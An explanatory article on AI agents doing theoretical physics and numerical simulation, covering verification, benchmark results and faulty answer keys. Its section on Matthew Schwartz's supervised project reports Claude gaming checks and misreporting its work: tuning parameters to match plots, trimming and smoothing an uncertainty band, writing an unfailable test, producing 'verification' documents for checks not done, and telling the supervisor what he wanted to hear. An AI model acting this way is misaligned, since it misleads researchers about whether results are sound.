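# AI agents in theoretical physics and numerical simulation: what they can do and how to verify their results

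## How a physics result is produced, and what an agent does at each stage

Theoretical physics describes natural systems with equations and works out their consequences. Some of that work is algebra. Much of the rest is numerical simulation, in which a program approximates solutions to equations that nobody can solve exactly, such as those for a star, a turbulent flow or a cooling piece of metal. Until recently, people planned and carried out every step, using software for the arithmetic. AI agents now derive equations, write and run simulations, and write up the findings, sometimes without human supervision along the way. These agents are built around large language models, which are programs trained on text that produce text, including mathematics and code.

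*Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides physics research into literature review, model building, derivation, simulation, interpretation and communication, with frequent movement back and forth between them. Even a problem as simple as a heated rod passes through nearly all of these stages, and something can go wrong at each one.

### Agents, harnesses and degrees of autonomy

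A language model by itself only returns text. An agent combines the model with software, called the harness, that lets it run code, search, read and write files, and act over many steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness assembles the text the model receives, runs the tools the model calls, stores the state of the work and returns each result to the model, which then picks its next action. For example, the documentation for Anthropic's coding product, quoted in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

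In a physics task, the agent might write a program to a file, run it, get an error message about mismatched arrays, edit the file, run it again and get a plot. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) says the harness's jobs include controlling when checks run and when the work may stop. This matters a great deal in physics, because an agent that stops at the first run without an error message will often stop too early.

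How much a person sees of the loop varies. Fleming, Hackett and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community*, a plan that particle theorists at American universities and national laboratories published in October 2026, describe three roles:

- A supervised research assistant does nontrivial work in close contact with physicists, who guide it, correct it and verify what it produces. New formulas for the scattering of gluons, the carriers of the strong nuclear force, came about in this way.
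- An autonomous scientific assistant applies established methods to tasks that are complex but predictable, such as routine calculations, running simulations and basic data analysis. A physicist may start such a run with one prompt and come back to a finished result.
- Autonomous scientists attack open research problems, either as a single long-running agent that builds on its own earlier work or as a team of agents with complementary roles.

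Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026) is a team of this last sort, with nine agents. A surveyor maps the known techniques and pitfalls, and a planner sets the strategy and lists conditions that any answer must satisfy. An orchestrator then assigns questions to a "researcher", which does derivations, or a "computer", which writes and runs Python. A reviewer tries to refute each candidate result before it counts as established. A senior critic looks for contradictions between results, an adjudicator rules on the critic's objections, and a formatter writes out the answer. An established result can later lose that status.

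These arrangements differ most in who would notice a mistake. A supervising physicist sees the intermediate equations, while a physicist who gives an agent a single prompt may see only a plot and a summary. In a team, other agents check the work, but if they all run on the same language model, a reviewer can miss a mistake for the same reason the first agent made it.

### From a question to a program

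*Spreading out* (Barba, Cooper and Forsyth, 2014), a lesson in an open course on numerical methods, includes a problem about a graphite rod one metre long, initially at 0 °C throughout. At time zero the left end goes to 100 °C and stays there. The task is to find how the temperature along the rod changes over time.

The question has no single answer because it doesn't say what happens at the right end, which could be insulated, keeping the heat in, or touching a block of ice that carries the heat away. Lu and colleagues observe that scientists usually ask about an ambiguity like this, whereas language models tend to pick one reading without justifying it. We will assume that the right end is insulated.

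The equation comes from two pieces of physics. Heat flows from hot to cold at a rate proportional to the steepness of the temperature profile, and energy is conserved. Together they give the heat equation,

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

where T is temperature, t time, x position along the rod and α the thermal diffusivity, which for this graphite is 0.00122 m²/s. In words: a point warms up when it is colder than the average of its immediate surroundings. The insulated end adds a boundary condition, ∂T/∂x = 0 at x = 1 m, meaning that no heat crosses it. An agent can do this derivation in text or with a computer algebra program. A slip of sign would give an equation in which hot spots grow sharper instead of fading, and most physicists would catch that quickly. An unstated assumption is harder to catch. The equation above ignores heat that escapes through the sides of the rod, and it takes α to be the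 same at every temperature. The algebra can be perfect and the equation still wrong for the rod on the bench. Lu and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of language models, which may reach for a textbook approximation without checking that it applies.

A computer cannot store the temperature at infinitely many points, so the next stage is discretisation, the replacement of continuous space and time by a finite grid and finite steps. Barba and colleagues use 51 points, which puts them Δx = 2 cm apart, and advance the temperatures in steps of length Δt. Differences between neighbouring points stand in for the derivatives, and the heat equation turns into a recipe for the next temperature at point i:

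new Tᵢ = Tᵢ + s (Tᵢ₊₁ − 2Tᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁), with s = αΔt/Δx²

The discretized equation differs slightly from the original. TU Delft's *Diffusion Equation*, a chapter of an online textbook, shows that this difference, called the truncation error, has one part proportional to Δt and another proportional to Δx². Halving the grid spacing and quartering the time step should therefore cut the error to about a quarter.

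The recipe becomes unstable when s exceeds 1/2. The next temperature at point i includes its present temperature multiplied by 1 − 2s, which is then negative, so making the point hotter now makes it colder at the next step. With s = 1, a single point at 100 °C among neighbours at zero goes to −100 °C after one step, 300 °C after two and −700 °C after three, far below absolute zero. On the 2 cm grid, keeping s at or below 1/2 requires a time step of at most 0.164 seconds.

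A solver is the program that carries out such a recipe. The recipe above is explicit, meaning it computes each new temperature directly from old ones. *Finite-Difference Approximations to the Heat Equation* (Recktenwald, 2004) compares it with an implicit scheme, which solves for all the new temperatures at once and stays stable however long the time step. An agent whose program has just blown up may well switch to the implicit scheme, and often should. But the implicit scheme can still be inaccurate when the time step is too long, and that error is harder to notice than a blow-up. A single implicit step of 164 seconds, a thousand times the explicit limit, gives a smooth profile with about 36 °C at the middle of the insulated rod, where the exact solution of the heat equation gives 45 °C.

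Other errors are plain programming mistakes. The first solver in the lesson by Barba and colleagues updates every interior point but never the last one, which stays at its initial 0 °C for the whole run. The program therefore holds the right end cold, although the problem doesn't call for that. The lesson does this on purpose and invites students to find out why the plot looks odd. One line of code fixes the error by copying the neighbouring temperature into the last point at every step. The fix is approximate, because it puts the zero slope halfway between the last two points and in effect shortens the rod by a centimetre. TU Delft avoids this with an imaginary grid point beyond the end.

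The remaining steps are to choose the settings, run the program and read the output. Barba and colleagues run 1,000 steps, or 164 seconds. By then the far end of an insulated rod should have reached about 23 °C, but the unrepaired program gives 0 °C. Over a longer run, the unrepaired program settles to a straight line from 100 °C down to 0 °C, while a truly insulated rod would warm to 100 °C throughout. The straight line is physically plausible because heat enters on the left and leaves on the right, and a textbook gives the same steady slope for a rod with one hot end and one cold end. An agent writing up this run could explain the slope fluently and correctly, but the explanation would apply to a rod with a cold end instead of an insulated one.

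That slope and the swings to 300 °C and −700 °C are artifacts, which are features of a result that come from the method or the description and not from the physical system. Other artifacts are subtler. For example, numerical dissipation is a loss of energy or sharpness that the discretisation causes and the equations do not contain. Coordinate artifacts are apparent effects that disappear or change when a physicist describes the same situation in other coordinates.

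### Parameters, verification and validation

The rod's length, its diffusivity and the 100 °C at its left end are physical parameters, which belong to the system being modelled. The grid spacing, the time step and the tolerance at which an iterative solver stops are numerical parameters, which should not affect the answer once they are fine enough. Changing the rod from graphite to steel should change the temperature curve, but halving an already small time step should leave it looking the same. If halving the step changes the curve, the result still depends partly on the discretization. A simulation's input file often lists both kinds of parameter side by side in the same format, and an agent can edit either just as easily.

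Engineers distinguish verification from validation. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), defines code verification as determining that the computer code implements the mathematical model correctly. (VVUQ stands for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification.) Code verification requires a problem with a known solution, so that the error can be measured as the grid gets finer. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in the run someone wants to use, where no exact answer exists. Validation compares the model with observations of the real system. For the rod, the program would be verified against an exact solution of the heat equation for an insulated end and the model validated against temperatures measured on graphite.

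ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2026) describes a program that computes the flight of a 0.2 kg ball launched at 50 m/s, with air drag. Comparing runs at several time steps gives an estimated numerical error of 2.78 m in the range, even at the shortest step. Over 10,000 runs with slightly varied inputs, the average computed range is 86.61 m, with a spread of 5.89 m that comes mostly from uncertainty about the drag coefficient. Ten real launches average 80.26 m. The model overshoots by 6.35 m, and the time step, the drag coefficient, unmodelled wind or the ball's spin might each account for some of that. An agent told to match the measurement could simply raise the drag coefficient until the two ranges agree, but the coefficient would then no longer describe the ball.

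Validation also covers only the conditions in which the data were taken. ASME's teaching example is a traffic model, which needs checking against data from rush hour rather than a quiet Sunday morning. The same limit applies to the rod. During the first 16 seconds, hardly any heat reaches the far end, and the correct and faulty programs agree to within a thousandth of a degree, so thermometer readings from that period would fit both.

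### Why physics gives an agent weak feedback

In ordinary programming, an agent learns of a mistake quickly because the compiler rejects the file or the program fails a test whose expected result somebody wrote beforehand. In physics, that expected result is often what the calculation is supposed to find. Hugging Face describes theoretical physics as especially hard for autonomous agents because a derivation has no compiler or test suite, experiments come later if at all, and most of the subject is not formalised enough for proof-checking software. In one of its examples, a language model produced a formula for the probability that a quantum computation stays uncorrupted. With the noise set to zero, the formula gives 25, although a probability cannot exceed 1. That single substitution would have exposed the error, but nothing in the process required the model to make it.

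Simulation code can run without errors and still be wrong. The faulty rod program completes its thousand steps without a warning and draws a smooth curve that stays between 0 and 100 °C. Refining the grid doesn't reveal the mistake, because the program then converges, at the expected rate, to the exact solution for a rod with a cold end. High test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute, doesn't reveal it either, because the mistake is a missing line and a single run executes every line that is in the solver. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) advises care with coverage scores in scientific code, since they tend to record that a line ran, regardless of the input values.

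So the agent does get some feedback, though it is weak. Fleming and colleagues call formal theory, the most mathematical part of particle physics, a natural testing ground for autonomous agents because its data arise from definitions and need no experiment to validate them. The heat equation also supplies conditions that any correct answer must meet. The heat in an insulated rod must grow by exactly the amount that enters on the left, and the far end must eventually warm up. The planner in *physics-intern* writes down such conditions before the main work starts, but a person or an agent has to think of the right ones. For example, the faulty program satisfies the true condition that the rod's temperature stays between 0 and 100 °C. Checking that the far end warms up catches the error, but an agent that forgot about the far end when writing the solver is not very likely to think of it when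 writing the test.

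## Research calculations with a checkable answer

An agent's physics is easiest to judge when someone already knows the answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) asked specialists for research problems they had solved but not published, and gave five agents 50 of these problems without hints. The best agent got the final answer right on 49. In February 2025, models still failed to solve most of the research-level problems in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025).

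### Fifty unpublished problems

Each problem had to relate to current research, and its answer had to be easy to verify, hard to guess and absent from the literature. This ruled out most work in progress, since physicists want to publish that themselves. Some contributors sent a result from their notes that they had never written up. More often they took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed something, such as the number of dimensions or how fast a vortex weakens with distance, until the published answer no longer revealed the new one.

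Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because they apply known techniques to a new case. A leading expert in the right area can solve one in about a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring specialty needs much longer. The topics range from wormholes to viruses that compete for bacteria, and the organisers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems. They asked for the hardest problems contributors could devise but also kept the ones that agents could solve, because they wanted a fair sample of difficult calculations rather than a set selected to make agents fail.

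In all but one of the problems, the answer is a number or a short list of numbers. Formulas are harder to grade because they can take many equivalent forms, and a program that compares two forms can make mistakes. One contributor asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a material. The organisers added values for the refractive index, the axion's speed and other quantities, and asked for the rate at two particular masses. Such numbers are very hard to guess, though a few answers are easier. One problem asks only how many independent terms a formula contains. The grade for these numerical problems depends only on the final numbers, so an agent can fail because of a slip in the last line of a sound derivation, or pass because two mistakes cancel.

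Each agent attempted the full set of problems once on each of two tracks. On the "realistic" track, agents could search the web and run their own programs, while on the "isolated" track they could only run programs. They had a virtual machine with two processors and 4 GB of memory, and eight hours per problem, or 20 hours for a group of linked problems about electrons in atoms and solids. There was no limit on cost.

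### Scores and costs

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost with web search | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 49 of 50 | 46 | $116 | $95 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 46 | 46 | $240 | $275 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 34 | 31 | $95 | $90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 27 | 25 | $37 | $36 |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 21 | 26 | $180 subscription | same subscription |

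With web search, Astra's answers cost $2.33 each on average. GLM scored low, but its two runs would have cost $683 at ordinary rates.

A single run on 50 problems leaves a wide margin of error. If the problems were a random sample from a larger pool, 49 correct answers would be consistent with a true success rate from about 90% to just under 100%, and 46 with a rate from 81% to 97%. The run therefore doesn't establish which of the top two agents is better, but both are clearly ahead of the other three.

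Removing web access made little difference, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. One problem is to find the allowed frequencies of a wave in a spacetime that a 2016 paper constructed. The spacetime is identified only by the paper's number and a few parameter values. A human would need the paper just to understand the notation, but Astra and Opus both solved the problem offline.

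Web access could also make results worse. In a problem about particles in a swirling flow, Opus took the starting conditions from a related paper instead of the prompt. Offline, it used the correct ones. GLM scored better without the web mostly because of the four linked problems, where a sign error early in its online run made all four answers wrong. But Astra failed three more problems offline than online, and it had wrongly declared two of those three impossible.

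### A worked example: the Page time of a black string

One of the problems concerns a black string, a black hole stretched along an extra direction, in a four-dimensional spacetime with negative curvature. Two surfaces called branes bound the spacetime and meet at an edge called the defect. The task, stated in a two-line prompt, is to find the Page time, the moment when the entropy that a black hole shares with its surroundings stops growing.

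Physicists calculate this entropy using holography, a framework that matches a quantum system to a spacetime with one more dimension. The entropy is proportional to the area of the smallest surface of a certain type, and here there are two candidates. One surface runs from the defect through the horizon to a matching defect on the other side, and its area grows with time. The other runs from the defect to a brane, and its area stays constant. The Page time is when the growing area equals the constant one.

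The natural way to begin is to find a 2020 paper that treats the same situation in five dimensions. The next step is to change the dimension. Let u be the distance coordinate from the defect towards the horizon, which sits at u = 1, and let μ be the angle that sweeps from one brane to the other. In a spacetime with D dimensions, the strength of gravity enters through the function

h(u) = 1 − u^(D−2)

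and a surface that ends on a brane has an area proportional to

∫ (u sin μ)^−(D−2) √(u² + u′²/h) dμ, with u′ = du/dμ.

Going from five dimensions to four changes the exponent from 3 to 2 in both places. The dimension can be checked against the temperature specified in the prompt, 1/(2π). This black string has temperature (D−2)/(4π), which is 1/(2π) in four dimensions and 3/(4π) in five.

The smallest surface satisfies a differential equation that nobody can solve with pen and paper, and a program can't simply start at the defect either, because the area formula blows up at u = 0. The remedy is a series expansion. Close to the defect, the surface must hug the middle direction, μ = π/2, and in four dimensions it departs from it as

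μ ≈ π/2 + c u²

with an unknown constant c. (In five dimensions the power is u³.) The program starts at a small value of u, where this approximation is very accurate. It then finds c by "shooting": it guesses a value, follows the surface outwards, checks whether the surface meets the brane at a right angle, and corrects the guess until it does. The horizon needs similar care because h is zero there. Finally, the program has to compare two areas that are both infinite, since space stretches without limit near the defect. Only their difference is finite, and the Page time is the time at which that difference reaches zero.

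Suvrat Raju, who coordinated the benchmark and had co-written the five-dimensional paper, took about a day to adapt his old calculation. Astra and Opus solved the problem on both tracks, and Astra's online run produced only about 13,000 tokens of output, roughly the length of a long article. The other three agents failed on both tracks. With web access, Gemini and GLM used formulas from the paper that hold only in five dimensions. Without it, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek computed the lengths of geodesics, the shortest curves between points, but the problem requires areas. Neither mistake makes a program crash. Lengths would have been correct in a three-dimensional spacetime, a common textbook case, but an area in four dimensions has two factors of 1/(u sin μ) under the integral and a length has one, so the shortest curve also has the wrong shape.

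### The problem that no agent solved

The one problem that defeated every agent shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it, with at most five terms, round coefficients and no derivative above the first. The contributor's equation was

f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550.

D^(1/5) and D^(1/3) are fractional derivatives, which extend derivatives to orders that aren't whole numbers and depend on the function's past as well as its present slope. The term f(t − 1) is the value of the function one unit of time earlier. Few physicists would expect either from the words "differential equation". The delay is also hard to notice because the function has the constant value −1.1 before t = 0, so for the first unit of time the last two terms are −550 and +550 and cancel.

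Chandra and colleagues concede that the problem might seem unfair. They kept it because researchers do face imprecise data and sometimes have to relax their starting assumptions to explain it. They would have accepted any equation that fitted the curve well by eye, but no agent found one. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay, but didn't search thoroughly for the coefficients. Inferring a law from its results is a different skill from working out the results of a known law, and one trick example is weak evidence of how well agents can infer laws.

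### When the answer key is wrong

*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that Astra at first scored nearly 90%. To find out where the model was struggling, Raju's team gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts rechecked their work and corrected subtle errors, and each time Astra's answer turned out to be right. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, had written one of the faulty solutions. He now runs about one of his old papers a day through Astra, and Kagan-Kans quotes him as saying that it comments on nearly every one.

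The team may have rechecked the answer key mainly where the best agent disagreed with it, which would miss any errors the two share. Shared errors are unlikely for most of these answers, because two separate calculations rarely arrive at the same wrong number to several digits. They are more likely where the calculations were not really separate, and some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. *PHYRD* (2026), another theoretical physics benchmark, handles disagreements between a model and the key sensibly. Its graders check both the model's answer and the reference solution against the question as stated, then apply their decision to every model.

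Faulty answer keys are common. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts in many fields, and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 250 questions from four physics benchmarks. Automatic graders had rejected the answers that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, gave to these questions. The reviewers attributed the rejection to a faulty question or key in 143 cases, a grading error in 95 and an error by the model in 12.

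Some of the errors are elementary. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same number. In another question, about the apparent angles between stars, the key gives −√2 for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), which can't be negative because a cosine never exceeds 1. The model answered 2 − √2, and the reviewer traced the difference to an arithmetic slip in the key's last line.

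These reviews can also inflate a model's score. On the four benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed and removed the defective ones before testing again, but defective questions that it had passed stayed in. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, this cut the number of questions from 202 to 116, and the model's score rose from 47% to 79%.

A wrong answer key does more damage when a language model marks the solutions. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models correct solutions together with a false answer labelled as known to be correct. This raised the share of solutions in which the models reported an error by 58 percentage points, and they usually claimed the error was in the middle of a sound derivation. Checking only the final answer can also miss bad reasoning, since 24 of 154 solutions with a correct final answer contained a false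 step. TheoPhysEval could not have caught such steps, although its organisers say that the physics in Astra's intermediate steps is often right too.

### CritPt: 32% or 88%?

CritPt is a set of 70 research-level challenges written by physicists. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a ranking of models on it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%. Sous, who co-authored the Yale-led audit, reports in the essay *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra did no better. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the problems in TheoPhysEval, whose organisers judge its problems to be more advanced on average than CritPt's.

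For the audit, Ansari and colleagues had specialists review 56 of the 70 challenges and work out new solutions, because the official ones are not public. Graded against these new solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the original questions. The specialists then found defects in 21 questions, repaired 19 and dropped two. On the remaining 54, the model averaged 87.5%. Claude Fable 5 went from 28.6% to 78.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 17.7% to 54.6%. Anthropic ran a separate review that corrected 31 questions, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version.

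The defects were often small omissions. One challenge is to find the lowest energy of a grid of interacting quantum spins, with the interaction strength set to 1. It doesn't specify whether the spins are the Pauli matrices or the Pauli matrices divided by two, and both conventions are common. Each term in the energy multiplies two spins, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. A model that uses a different convention from the answer key is marked wrong even if its calculation is correct.

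Unclear questions explain only a small part of the gap, however, because most of the rise came before the repairs. The choice of 56 challenges can't explain it either, since GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored 66% on the full set even if it had failed all 14 of the others. The remaining possible explanations are wrong official answers, a grader that rejects correct ones, and differences in how the model was set up, such as its access to tools. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without the official solutions. The new solutions may contain mistakes too, since a single specialist handled each challenge and could use AI. Still, two separate reviews put leading models near 88%, and the original 32% is clearly far too low as a measure of what they can calculate. DoNews' *CritPt*, a Chinese technology news page, announces a second version of the benchmark, again with 70 problems.

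The failures that remain after all the corrections resemble those on the black string. In one problem, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found three symmetry factors, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. In another, it took a minus sign from a paper that computes a related but different quantity. Ansari and colleagues also describe solutions that hold for only part of the range the question allows. In all of these cases, the model handled the physics but made mistakes about what the question asked or where a result applies.

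### What a calculation benchmark leaves out

A calculation with a definite answer comes late in theoretical research, after someone has constructed a theory, chosen a question worth asking about it and put that question in a form that can be calculated. These steps are already done in the prompts of TheoPhysEval, CritPt and PRL-Bench, a benchmark built around longer research tasks.

Chandra and colleagues think that agents are much weaker at these earlier stages. When a problem turns out to be too hard, a good physicist looks for a simpler one that is just as interesting, but in their experience agents don't do this well. When they asked agents to propose new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a human might find uninteresting. They conclude that nobody can yet expect an agent to solve a major physics problem alone. They can't quantify any of this, and they acknowledge that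 other researchers may have had different experiences.

Sous similarly says that agents drift over the course of a project, forget results they have already established and often can't tell what to do next. He thinks the hardest part of physics is deciding which calculation matters. His example is Robert Laughlin, who in 1983 explained the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange behaviour of electrons in a strong magnetic field. No computer could handle a direct calculation with so many electrons, so Laughlin guessed the form of the solution from its symmetry and limiting behaviour.

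Ansari and colleagues tested agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using the kind of harness that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made much less progress than in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems. Poor judgement about what to try is only one of many possible reasons for this.

Physicists disagree about how long the human advantage will last. At a meeting reported by Physics World, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, disagreed with the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz and argued that asking good questions is still entirely a human job. He reasoned that language models give the consensus answer to a hard question, while the best physics comes from answers that depart from it. The benchmarks provide no evidence on this point, because each of their problems has an answer that an expert already accepts.

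Many physicists use agents for the kind of work the benchmarks measure. Juan Maldacena, a leading theorist, told Kagan-Kans that he uses OpenAI's models for calculations and literature searches, and Karch keeps agents running around the clock. According to the physics blog 4gravitons, the agent in a recent nine-loop calculation in particle theory followed a difficult but known method, so the result is little evidence of whether agents can make field-defining breakthroughs.

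Raju told Kagan-Kans that he won't make a second version of his benchmark, because contributors had already sent the hardest well-defined problems they could. Testing judgement would take a different design. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes one from another field, in which an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade its work. The agent has to choose its own hypotheses and abandon the bad ones, but it doesn't choose the question. The researchers tried this with two papers on machine learning and titled their essay about it *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. A physics version would be a far greater burden on contributors than TheoPhysEval was, because they would have to hold back a whole paper and then read everything the agent wrote.

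## Long derivations and multi-step research projects

A research project may take a hundred steps, most of which build on earlier ones, and unlike a benchmark problem, it has no known answer to check the result against. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of finishing a hundred steps without a mistake. Halving the error rate would raise that chance to 61%. Catching and repairing nine out of ten mistakes as they happen would instead raise it to 90%.

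In practice the errors aren't independent. A wrong formula near the start spoils everything after it, even if the later algebra is perfect, and the later results will still agree with each other because they all contain the same mistake. Conventions can also change partway through. Some physicists define a quantity with a factor of 2π that others leave out, and a project that uses one definition in step 3 and the other in step 60 may not contain any line that looks wrong.

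Anthropic's Claude models recently carried out two long calculations in particle physics. In the first, a physicist spent more than 50 hours directing the agent and finding its mistakes. In the second, the agent ran for days on a single prompt, and the leading expert on the problem confirmed the result.

### A supervised calculation with 102 tasks

In the last two weeks of December 2025, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about particle collisions. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post that Anthropic published in March, describes in unusual detail what went wrong. Schwartz picked a problem suitable for a second-year graduate student because he was confident he could do it himself and check every step.

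The C-parameter describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide at high energy. It ranges from 0 for two narrow jets in opposite directions to 1 for particles spread evenly in all directions. If only three particles come out, they lie in a plane, and C can't exceed 3/4. The simplest calculation therefore predicts a sudden drop at 3/4, and the corrections to it contain logarithms that grow without limit near that value. Physicists call this feature a Sudakov shoulder. Resummation fixes the problem by adding up the largest logarithms from all orders of the approximation, so that the total stays finite.

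Resummation depends on a factorization formula, which splits the prediction into pieces that physicists can calculate separately. Schematically,

prediction = H × J × S

where H describes the collision itself, J the narrow jets and S the low-energy ("soft") radiation between them. In the full formula, integrals take the place of some of the multiplication signs.

Schwartz first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from one prompt, and they all failed. He then limited himself to giving Claude text prompts. He couldn't edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in other models' work. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each drafted a plan, and the merged version had 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude kept a file for each task and a summary for each stage, so it could look up earlier results instead of holding them in its context.

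The first pass through the seven stages took about two and a half hours. Claude needed some supervision during it, because it reported that it was ready for stage 2 after finishing only seven of the 14 tasks in stage 1. By the end of the third day, it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft, with plots in which the theory agreed with a simulation.

When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match, with no derivation from the theory, instead of looking for the errors behind the mismatch. When he questioned a term containing ln 3, Claude replied that it had just been masking the problem.

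### The errors and how Schwartz corrected them

The most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which the rest of the paper depended. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. Claude had not been able to find the error, and Schwartz didn't notice it right away either, since the formula looked natural. He needed hours to confirm that the part describing the jets was wrong. When he told Claude in a single prompt to derive a new jet function from first principles, it did so and then corrected the results that depended on it.

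Claude failed in a different way on the uncertainty band. H, J and S each involve an energy scale that the physicist has to choose, and physicists usually estimate the uncertainty by varying all these scales and seeing how far the prediction moves. Schwartz asked Claude to do this, but Claude decided that the variations from H were too large and left them out, then altered the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked excellent, but when Schwartz discovered what Claude had done, he concluded that he would have to check every step himself. He says the final plot is correct after many cross-checks. It looks much like the false one, so nobody could have told them apart by eye.

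Claude also reported checks that it had not done. Schwartz asked it to verify that the resummed formula, when expanded, reproduced the ordinary order-by-order calculation. Claude kept producing "verification" documents with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. In the code, it had replaced the required formula with a simpler one, the known result multiplied by a suppression factor. Setting that factor to 1 returns the known result even if the physics is wrong, so the test could not fail.

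Schwartz's remedy was to prescribe the standard checks of the field one at a time. In one of them, the physicist changes an arbitrary energy scale μ that appears in H, J and S. The scale has no physical meaning, so its effects must cancel:

d(H × J × S)/dμ = 0

If one of the three pieces is wrong, something is usually left over. Another check is to expand the resummed formula and compare it term by term with an existing calculation by other physicists. Schwartz had to tell Claude which checks to use, but Claude then carried out each one in about five minutes. Each check exposed errors in the equations or the code. Schwartz thinks a student who had never done these checks might need two weeks for each.

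Schwartz also kept telling Claude to check again, because it tended to stop after finding one error. Claude had a standing instruction to show each calculation or else write "I don't know". These measures helped, but not enough. If he pressed too hard, Claude would eventually give the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it was justified.

Other models were useful reviewers. Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in full and gave the calculations to GPT and Gemini to check. In the calculation of S, Claude's draft had stated without derivation how soft radiation changes C, and the statement was wrong. GPT solved the integral, and Claude put the solution into the paper. It was usually a good sign when all three models agreed, but Schwartz still found a few places where all of them had missed terms.

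One of these concerned a convention for removing infinities. In calculations like this one, an infinite quantity typically appears in the combination

1/ε − γ + ln 4π

where ε shrinks to zero and γ is a constant of about 0.577. The convention used here, called MS-bar, removes all three terms, while an older one removes only 1/ε. None of the models applied MS-bar correctly, and a stray ln 4π, about 2.5, stayed in the result until Schwartz dealt with it. The models had probably learned from the same textbooks, which mix these conventions.

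The project went through 110 drafts, 270 sessions and 36 million tokens. Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours on it and estimates that the same work would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. If his estimate is right, the project went six to eleven times faster than it would have if he had worked alone. The speed also depended on a supervisor who could recognise a wrong jet function. A physicist without that knowledge could have had a professional-looking but incorrect paper after three days.

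Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* describes another collaboration with Claude, in which the model found an essentially correct route to a proof that Francesco Zamponi and his colleagues had sought for years. The first version contained minor mathematical errors and needed several rounds of correction. Zamponi credits the AI with the core intuition that the solution was much simpler than the ones the physicists had been looking for.

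### What a nine-loop amplitude is

The second project began when Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former particle theorist, publicly challenged AI companies to solve one of his old field's big problems with the computing power an academic can afford. His blog post of 7 August, 4 gravitons' *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026), listed several candidates, including the six-particle amplitude in N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory to nine loops.

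A scattering amplitude is a formula from which physicists calculate the probability of each outcome when particles collide. They can rarely find it exactly, so they build it up as a series:

A = A₀ + g A₁ + g² A₂ + …

Here g measures the strength of the force, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the corrections with one loop, two loops and more. The name comes from the closed loops in the diagrams that represent each correction. Each extra loop makes the answer more precise, but the amount of computation typically grows exponentially or faster with the number of loops. Most calculations stop at two or three loops.

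N=4 super-Yang-Mills is an idealised relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force. It doesn't describe the real world, but its high degree of symmetry makes it useful for developing methods. Physicists usually study its "planar" version, which keeps only the diagrams that can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing lines. Lance Dixon of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory and his collaborators extended planar calculations from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. Eight loops was still the record when Dixon and Li reviewed the subject at a conference in April (*Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory*, 2026).

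Von Hippel chose this problem because known methods could solve it in principle, given enough computing power. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains that progress in mathematics comes from ideas, and nobody quite knows how hard an idea is to find until somebody has found it. The difficulty of a computation seemed easier to judge in advance.

### The bootstrap

The direct way to find an amplitude is to draw all the diagrams and work out an integral for each, which is impractical at this many loops. The bootstrap method avoids the integrals. It starts with a list of functions F₁, F₂, … that might appear in the answer and writes the amplitude as

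A = c₁F₁ + c₂F₂ + c₃F₃ + …

where the c's are unknown fractions or whole numbers. Each known property of the amplitude then gives equations that these numbers must satisfy.

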